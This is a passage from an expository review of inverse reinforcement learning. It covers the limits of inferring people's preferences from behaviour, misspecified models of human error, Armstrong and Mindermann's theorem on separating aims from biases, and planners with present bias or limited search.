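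The observer can narrow down the reward function further by seeing the choices it leads to under different conditions. Suppose that a second traveller shares the first one's tastes but is less patient, with β = 0.8. If both really gained 9 at the café and lost 10 on leaving it, the second would discount the later loss to 8 and be drawn to the café. If she isn't drawn to it, the observer can rule out that reward function.

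Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether observing two experts is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. They write the two policies as linear equations with 2N unknowns, which are the values of the N states in each expert's environment. Two experts are enough if and only if the matrix of those equations has rank 2N − 1. The experts may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. The test assumes that they follow softmax policies and have the same reward function, so if the second traveller simply dislikes coffee, the observer will draw the wrong conclusion from the comparison.

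Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts cannot fully reveal the reward function if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. A person may enjoy every sunny day more than every wet one, whatever she does, and this will never affect her choices. Her preference matters for assessing her welfare but not for predicting her behaviour. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which observing two experts is enough to find the best policy in a third environment, even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

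### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route study that is the largest published application of IRL Rawat and Rust know of. Its decision problem has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns between them. The researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from other dates in the same two weeks. Their reward function used features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. It also had a separate parameter for every permitted turn, which brought the total to 360 million parameters.

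The researchers counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. For driving worldwide, always choosing the fastest route succeeded on 38.9% of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns raised this to 42.8%, and the IRL model reached 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller set of cities, the IRL model raised the figure from 44.8% to 55.6%.

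The researchers also compared behavioural models on the same driving data from nine metropolitan areas, using the same kind of reward function. A method that assumes drivers take the single best route matched 46.8% of trips. Boltzmann rationality matched 49.9% and maximum entropy 50.1%. The best result, 50.3%, came from a hybrid in which drivers weigh up all the paths for the next ten steps and then take the best route from there. Allowing for imperfect choice improved the predictions, but the form of the imperfection made little difference.

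This result is strong evidence that the model predicts well, but weaker evidence that it found what travellers want. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so some of them were probably following its earlier advice. One learned reward clearly reflects a data error rather than drivers' taste. Google's data wrongly treated a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, which never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour by giving that stretch a large positive reward. The researchers expect some learned rewards to differ from users' true preferences, even though they tried to remove poor routes from the data.

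### Cake, salad and impulse

In the canteen example, a wrong behavioural model can reverse the conclusion about which food the woman prefers. Suppose she acts on impulse at 70 of her 100 lunches and always takes cake when she does. At the other 30 she stops to think, and takes cake 10 times and salad 20 times. Her considered choices give a scaled preference for cake of ln(10/20), or about −0.69. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality at all 100 lunches would have counted 80 cakes and 20 salads, and reported +1.39.

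The answer depends on how many of her lunches the observer puts down to impulse:

| Lunches taken on impulse | Cake's share of considered lunches | Scaled preference for cake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 33% | −0.69 |

All four rows predict cake at 80% of lunches, so they fit the record equally well. A longer record would not help, because a million lunches in the same proportions would only make the observer more certain of the figure he had derived from his assumption. The canteen's manager can ignore the problem if she only wants to know how much cake to order. But a friend who wants to order what the woman would choose on reflection needs to know what share of her choices are impulses, which cannot be learned from the record.

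### Wrong assumptions about the options

The arithmetic is the same if the woman never acts on impulse but the canteen runs out of salad on 70 of the 100 days. An observer who didn't know this would treat 70 forced choices as signs of a preference for cake. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

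A softmax model calculates the probability of a choice by dividing by a sum over all the options. If the observer includes an option that the person never considered, he treats it as one she rejected. Freedman and colleagues tested the effects of getting the options wrong in small simulated grids, where a person had to reach a goal and might meet lava on the way. The simulated person chose the best path from one set, while the robot assumed that she had chosen from a different set.

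Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch, and the median loss was zero in each because the robot often ended up with an equally good policy despite its error. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. But a few errors caused large losses, and the worst occurred when the person's options did not include the best path and each set contained paths that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice as evidence for the opposite of what she wants.

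The robot also made mistakes when the simulated person had a plausible human habit. People tend to think of a goal as the place to stop, so in one grid she considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it badly misjudged how she felt about lava. Freedman and colleagues note that a robot can sometimes detect such errors. If the person does something the robot thought was impossible, its list of her options must be wrong, and they advise it to fall back on a safe policy.

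### Which errors each model tolerates

Impulses and missing options are two of many things that can make the behavioural model wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to find every departure from the standard models under which the inference still works. Let g be the agent's real planner and f the one the observer assumes. The observer sees the policy g(R), where R is the true reward function, and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R.

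Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, R and R′ must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Neither requires the observer to get the strength of a preference right. The results are:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
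|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | None | None, and the ranking is out of reach even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value of η only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong value of σ only |

The canteen example fits the second row. If the woman chooses 40% of her lunches on impulse, she prefers cake and takes it most often, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the direction of her preference right but its strength wrong. If she chooses 70% on impulse, she prefers salad but usually takes cake, so she no longer meets the condition and the observer wrongly concludes that she prefers cake.

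Boltzmann rationality has an advantage over strict optimality because people's mistakes do not have to follow its exponential formula, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. But a systematic bias can make a worse action more common, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences cannot directly check whether this has happened.

The table also assumes that the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. This matters for agents with false beliefs, because a driver who thinks a side street is open plans with different transition probabilities from an observer who knows it is closed. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that an observer who was nearly right about these numbers would get nearly the right answer,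 but left the question for later work.

### Why small errors can have large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate found that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard model of the agent's behaviour can guarantee an error below 0.5.

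The example of the traveller at the station shows why. Suppose the observer assumes β = 0.9 when her real discount factor is 0.89, and considers a reward function that adds 900 for walking to the café and subtracts 1,000 for walking on from there. With β = 0.9 these cancel out, so he cannot rule it out by watching her. With her real discount factor, the loss counts for only 890, so the café route gains 10. If she really prefers the direct route by less than 10, the inferred reward function wrongly favours the café route. Larger numbers would increase the distortion, however close the two discount factors were.

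Mistaken transition probabilities cause a similar problem, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with an agent on slippery ground. Suppose that a woman who sets out east across ice ends up due east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. She may get a reward of 1 for each of these moves, or −1 for moving due east and 2 for each diagonal. Both sets of rewards average 1, so she heads east in either case. An observer who thinks the ground is dry will believe that she always moves due east, and will infer that she likes doing so. If the second set of rewards is the true one, she dislikes it.

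A third result, proved by Skalse and Abate, is that for any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward function, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy, such as one caused by limited data, can reverse the inferred ranking. In the simplest cases, the agents are close to indifferent. Someone who takes cake 50.1% of the time and someone who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. This error is not very worrying, since neither cares much. Requiring reward functions to have a minimum overall size does not remove the problem, because a large shaping term can meet the minimum without affecting behaviour.

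These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions can break the guarantee. They do not show that a typical error in the discount factor leads to a large mistake. A sensible observer might dismiss a reward function that gives 900 for reaching a café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such functions could restore some guarantees, but the observer must then be sure of not having excluded the true one.

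How much this matters depends on what IRL is used for. In a longer article from November 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate analyse ambiguity and misspecification in a single framework. They note that someone using IRL to copy a skill does not need the demonstrator's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help. Google's route recommendations are close to this case. The theorems are a much bigger problem for someone who wants to learn what a person values and then act on it in new circumstances.

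### More favourable conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a negative result. It concerns problems with continuous actions, such as steering, where the observer estimates a list of reward parameters θ. They proved that, for any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose parameters the observer estimates with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

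To build this human, Hong and colleagues changed her behaviour at exactly the points that appear in the data and almost nowhere else. They doubt that real people are like this. Under a further condition called strong log-concavity, they proved that

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ̂ is the observer's estimate, c measures how strongly the condition holds, and D is the average difference between the real and assumed policies in the states the person visits. (They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) Halving D halves the bound, so work on better models of people would pay off in more accurate rewards. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action has started to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues think this holds for many natural biases, but they also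 describe a simple navigation problem where it fails.

They then tested the idea in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with several simulated biases or with a bias they derived from real players' data.

Skalse and Abate raised three objections in 2024. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They measure error by the distance between parameters, but two reward functions with close parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They also leave largely open how often strong log-concavity holds. The first two objections limit what the bound can establish about preferences. The experiments are still useful evidence that the worst cases do not occur everywhere.

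None of this protects an observer whose model is badly wrong. In experiments reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead, so she went to a poor reward nearby and missed a better one further off. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good. The same assumption is also badly wrong for the woman at the canteen who eats on impulse 70% of the time. Given her real preference, Boltzmann rationality with η = 1 predicts that she takes cake at a third of her lunches, but she takes it at 80%.

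## Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

The observer at the canteen got the woman's preference backwards because he assumed the wrong planner. He could instead try to infer both the planner and the reward function from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot work without further assumptions, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They also argue that preferring simple explanations would not solve the problem.

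### Every reward function fits

A decomposition of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce a policy only if it returns that policy for some reward function.

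Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it shows that behaviour alone does not restrict what the agent might want. They see this as a case of the is-ought problem. Watching the agent in more environments can reduce some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because a planner that ignores its reward function can match the agent's behaviour in every environment.

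Someone who wants to help the agent cannot play safe either. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for R:

Reg(π,R) = V*(R) − V(π,R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. By this theorem, any policy the helper follows has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. To see why, let M be that largest regret and R a reward function under which it occurs. Reversing the sign of R reverses the sign of every policy's value, so the helper's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst values under R. That gap is at least M, so one of the two regrets must be at least M/2.

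Suppose a helper must decide whether to bring a woman cigarettes. Either she gains 1 each day she has them and loses 1 each day she doesn't, or the reverse. If he guesses wrong, his regret is 2 a day. If he brings them every other day, she averages 0 in both cases and his regret is 1 a day. No other plan guarantees a lower regret.

### Three degenerate explanations of a smoker

Suppose the woman smokes every day. She may enjoy it, or she may want to stop and keep giving in, or she may underestimate the danger. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three stranger explanations, which they call degenerate and which anyone could construct from her policy without knowing anything else about her:

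| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for smoking, 0 for abstaining | She likes smoking and does what she likes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for smoking, 0 for abstaining | She hates smoking and always does what she hates |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for both | She has no aims, and smokes anyway |

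The full versions cover everything she does. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to her actual choice in every state, so on days when she misses her bus, she wanted to miss it. This pair and the indifferent one imply that she never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy pair implies that she makes one at every step. (A similar trick can fit any conduct to any set of obligations, if the agent may break them.)

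More plausible explanations also have opposites that fit equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both signs leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose the woman really wants a long life but gives too much weight to the pleasure of the next cigarette. Under the reversed explanation, she wants to die young, and her planner thwarts that aim about as competently as the real one pursues a long life.

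### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue that the degenerate pairs do well by this measure:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction, to apply one to the other, before it outputs the policy. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
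2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short extra instruction to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the instruction is to return this policy for every reward function and to set all rewards to zero.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as a decomposition can be.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million bits long, and each extra instruction takes 100 bits. Then every decomposition takes at least 999,900 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function also adds little to the program's length, because it takes only two minus signs.

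Armstrong and Mindermann think the true pair is much longer, because it must also specify which choices are errors and how serious they are. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what she will pay for something. A full description of her planner would have to give the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

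### What is proved and what is conjectured

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs, or reverse the signs, add at most a small number c to a program's length. They call such languages c-reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

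| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| Any policy a helper follows risks at least half the maximum regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c of the shortest decomposition | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| Reversing both signs changes the length by at most c | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

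The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. The shortest program for the smoker's policy might run her true planner on her true reward function. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program, and could be slightly longer than the true pair. Pointing out that human biases are complicated doesn't answer this objection, because a policy that results from them is complicated too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue more convincingly that knowing the policy still leaves many choices about what to call an error. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, found that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy does not settle these disagreements, any decomposition that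 favours one answer needs extra information. This makes the conjecture plausible, but a short rule for settling the disagreements might still exist.

The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, but a small difference in length can matter a great deal. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable. The proof does not show that the true pair is the shorter one. A quirk of the observer's programming language could therefore make an observer who relied on simplicity very confident that the smoker wants to die young.

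Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the observer also counts a program's running time, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch a proof for the other two pairs, and it needs a further assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but probably not a mixture, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

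### When only prediction matters

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour, like the canteen's manager, can ignore this problem, because every decomposition of a policy predicts the same actions. This also helps answer the objection that the argument would undermine Occam's razor in physics. The claim that there are no laws, and that events simply happen in the order they do, would fit every observation. But physicists can often test rival theories by changing the conditions and observing the result. A helper who changes the smoker's conditions learns what she does in the new ones. Her policy already covers those conditions, so every decomposition of it predicts the same behaviour there too.

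In practice, nobody knows a person's whole policy, so predicting what she will do in new conditions also takes assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible in a changed environment when several models of the agent's beliefs and rewards fit its past behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that some, but not all, predictions about new conditions are the same under every model that fits the data.

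### Limiting the planners

An observer who considers only plausible planners can reject the three degenerate pairs. Stronger assumptions about the planner then let him learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. From such an agent, the observer can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, he can bound the error in his reward estimates. This assumption is demanding because an agent who fits it perfectly must know the exact value of every action.

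Even when an observer considers only two plausible planners, an agent's behaviour can fail to show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulation, which could include a cigarette advertisement. Suppose a woman smokes only after she has seen one, and the observer assumes she is either always rational or rational until the advertisement overrides her judgement. If she is always rational, she must want to smoke once she has seen it. If it overrides her judgement, she may still want not to smoke, or she may happen to want to smoke anyway. All three explanations fit her behaviour.

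Some narrower assumptions let an observer infer more. Consider a doctor who treats patients when she thinks the chance of a disease is above 20%. If she weighs the harms correctly, she considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment, because the expected harms are equal at that threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Laidlaw (2021) studied such yes-or-no decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* and found that more uncertainty makes these trade-offs easier to learn. An observer can sometimes recover them exactly even from people who decide suboptimally, but must still assume something about how they decide, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

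Even when a model has a unique answer in principle, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to find it. Economists often describe present bias with two numbers, an ordinary discount factor β and an extra factor b that reduces the value of everything after today. A reward tomorrow counts for bβ and a reward the day after for bβ². *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that unlimited data would determine both numbers, but that realistic samples are likely to determine only their product precisely. A reward tomorrow counts for 0.665 whether b = 0.7 and β = 0.95 or b = 0.95 and β = 0.7. Someone with the first pair of values has a strong bias towards the present, while someone with the second is mostly just impatient.

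An observer who knows the reward function can sometimes infer the agent's errors from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis players serving. It is reasonable to assume that the players want to win, and with some restrictions on the form of their beliefs, the observer can then infer from their choices what they believe about their chances.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn this into a general method. Suppose a woman has watched a fair coin come up heads six times. She can bet on heads and win $1 with probability 0.55 if she is right, or on tails and win $1 with probability 0.45 if she is right. She picks tails. If she likes money and does not care how coins land, she must think tails is more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. She then asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads.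 Someone who knows about her mistake can infer that she prefers blueberries.

A gambler who bets on tails after a run of heads may wrongly believe that tails is due, or she may enjoy making that bet. Kőszegi and Rabin call a preference for such bets "wacky" and dismiss it because the gambler's fallacy explains her behaviour in many other settings. This is sensible, but her bets alone do not justify ruling out the preference.

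Even economists who assume perfect rationality need assumptions that choices alone cannot test. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, consider someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if death were her only option, because she dislikes having the choice. Her choices cannot rule this out, because she can choose only when she has options, so we rely on common sense to reject it.

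Limiting the set of possible planners therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it requires an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm. Skalse and Abate found that slightly wrong assumptions of this kind can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Evidence from the brain or the agent's past

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, so evidence about how an agent produces its policy could help separate its aims from its errors. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could read her decision procedure and saw that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she instead estimated it from Bob's confident manner and called when it was below half, we would conclude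 that she wanted him to win.

Examining an agent's decision procedure can separate its aims from its errors only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. A program might have a variable labelled "chance of winning", but brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity represents a desire and which a belief. Even with a complete wiring diagram, the neuroscientist would need to add assumptions, perhaps good ones based on knowledge of people.

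The history of a habit can also help separate aims from errors. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a 2002 experiment in which heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Satiated addicts valued it less than deprived ones, although both groups were choosing for the same future circumstances. Kőszegi and Rabin take this as evidence that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they do not currently feel. If 16-year-olds make the same mistake about tobacco, a smoker's habit may have begun with an error. The experiment is good evidence that some addicts wrongly predicted how much they would want the dose, but their choices alone do not show whether the satiated addicts valued it too little or the deprived ones valued it too much.

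Reinterpreting biases as behaviour that was rational in our ancestors' environment is less promising. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would assume people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for, which they think is certainly false.

### Learning biases from data

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributed her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a computer could learn such biases from data, without a programmer specifying them.

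Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume something. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allowed the computer to conclude that a competent person was trying to minimise the reverse of her real reward, so they added a further assumption in one of two forms:

- The computer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns her planner from those tasks and uses it to infer her rewards in the rest.
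- The person is close to optimal. The computer first trains its model of the planner on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

The people were simulated, and moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise, which made 12 in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards:

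| Treatment of the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best. On new grids it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from an optimal planner. But its inferred rewards were nearly worthless, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

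Learning the planner improved on the better fixed assumption by 7 to 10 percentage points. But every method in the table used a neural network that only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%, from 86.9% for the method with known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases. This is right for most of the agents without noise, but the exact calculation often did badly for the noisy ones, and it averaged only 71.9% over all 12 agents. The experiment also involved no real people, whose biases may differ from one task to another.

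### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that favour one decomposition over another that produces the same policy.

Armstrong's first proposal is to trust expressions of regret. If the smoker says she wishes she had not smoked today, an observer who believes her can reject the greedy and indifferent pairs. The anti-greedy pair survives because it implies that she hates smoking, as she says. It also implies that she hates saying so, but says it because she always does what she hates. The observer could reject this pair by also believing her when she says she is glad she had breakfast.

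Regret is not always reliable, though. The smoker may express it to please her doctor, and some people regret almost everything they do. In his essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a machine to recognise insincere statements from labelled examples. He points out that the labels would also be people's statements, so the machine would still need a way to tell which statements to trust.

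Armstrong's other proposal is to use shared judgements about what is irrational. He compares three experiments in which something unrelated to a product changes what people offer for it. In the first they hear a random number, in the second the seller insults or compliments them, and in the third the seller does so while the whole world watches. Armstrong considers the response to the random number a bias, the response to the public insult perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is much the same in each case, so the difference must come from a view about what should matter to people. He thinks this view depends on the stories people tell about themselves, in which pride and shame count as real motives and a fondness for random numbers does not. He suggests teaching a machine to recognise the main emotions and stories before letting it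 interpret what people say about their values.

A reader of the essay replied that almost any supposed bias could be a taste. For example, economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem attractive but together leave a person poorer. But a person who enjoyed making the trades would just be paying for entertainment. We reject this explanation because we assume people do not care about such things, and that assumption is itself normative. Armstrong accepts that his proposals are vague and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values very differently.

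An observer can rely less on other people's judgements by asking the agent for her own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she could reconsider, and many people changed their choices to fit the rule. This is fairly good evidence that they saw the original choices as mistakes. Using this method still requires assuming that second thoughts are better than first ones, but a smoker's second thoughts, for example, may depend on how recently she smoked.

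Nobody knows how many normative assumptions an observer would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", would be enough for a machine to make sense of everything people have written about their motives. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste and has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The machine would make serious mistakes as soon as it went beyond its examples, and greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would be unclear.

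## Modelling an agent's errors or limiting their size

An observer can model a person's errors by specifying a planner that makes them, then infer which reward function would lead that planner to the observed behaviour. Alternatively, the observer can leave the form of the errors open and assume only a limit on how much reward the person loses through them. A correct model of the errors can reveal preferences that run against most of the person's choices, but an incorrect one can mislead the observer badly. Assuming only a limit requires less knowledge but usually leaves more reward functions possible.

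### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, described a planner with two sources of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. A reward u that arrives after a delay d is worth

u / (1 + kd),

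where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and delays in days, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days ($3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23), and will change her mind when the 30th day comes.

A naive planner does not foresee this. She predicts her later choices using delays measured from today, so she expects her future self to rank the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero for each later choice, so she correctly predicts what she will do.

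In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest way to the café passes the shop. Another branch of the doughnut chain is nearer but in a different direction. Suppose the café is worth 10, a doughnut is worth 5, k = 1 and delays are in minutes.

| Option | Value at the start | Value one minute from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at the nearer branch, 7 minutes away | 5/8 = 0.63 | |
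| Doughnut at the shop on the way, 9 minutes away | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/2 = 2.50 |
| Café by the short route, 12 minutes away | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| Café by a detour, 14 minutes away | 10/15 = 0.67 | |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the short route and eats a doughnut on the way. Beth is sophisticated and takes the detour, because she knows that on the short route she would eat a doughnut, which is worth 0.50 to her now.

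No fixed preference explains Alice's walk, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted a doughnut from the start. An observer must conclude either that she chooses very randomly or that she is naive. Suppose she is naive and the observer knows k and the value of a doughnut. Then the café must be worth more than 8.1 to her, or she would not have set off for it, and less than 12.5, or she would have walked past the shop.

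Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading to a noodle shop on the longer route and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues represent her beliefs as probabilities that each shop is open, which she updates as she gets closer. Their program then gives a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness that could have produced the walk.

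They compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They were told that the walker knew the facts, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Another 71 people saw a single walk without this background. They more often explained it by false beliefs or simple preferences, and their top three explanations were the same as the program's.

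In the last experiment, the walker ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54% said she preferred the café. A split this close could easily be chance, but it suggests that many people do more than count choices. Agreement with people cannot show that the program is right, because they may share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues made finding a better standard a priority for later work.

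Naive and sophisticated planners often behave alike, so a detour that distinguishes them is unusually good evidence. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives a two-period example in which both make the same poor choice for different reasons. According to *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), observers who see only when people act must assume details of how payoffs vary to infer the strength of the bias. The paper finds no convincing economic reason for such assumptions in most settings. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) proves that choices can determine the bias, but only for a fully sophisticated agent. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* also assumes sophistication, and its method does not readily extend to people who only partly foresee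 their own bias.

### Planners who stop searching

People also make mistakes because planning is hard. A chess player who misses a winning sacrifice still wants to win but did not look far enough ahead. Boltzmann rationality models such mistakes poorly because it makes the chance of a mistake depend on how much worse the move is, not on how hard the better move is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a maze in which an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find.

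Jacob and colleagues assume each agent has an unknown search budget, such as the number of moves it looks ahead, and infer the budget together with the reward function. Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a single 20-step run also produces the answers for every smaller budget, which reduces the computation needed to compare budgets.

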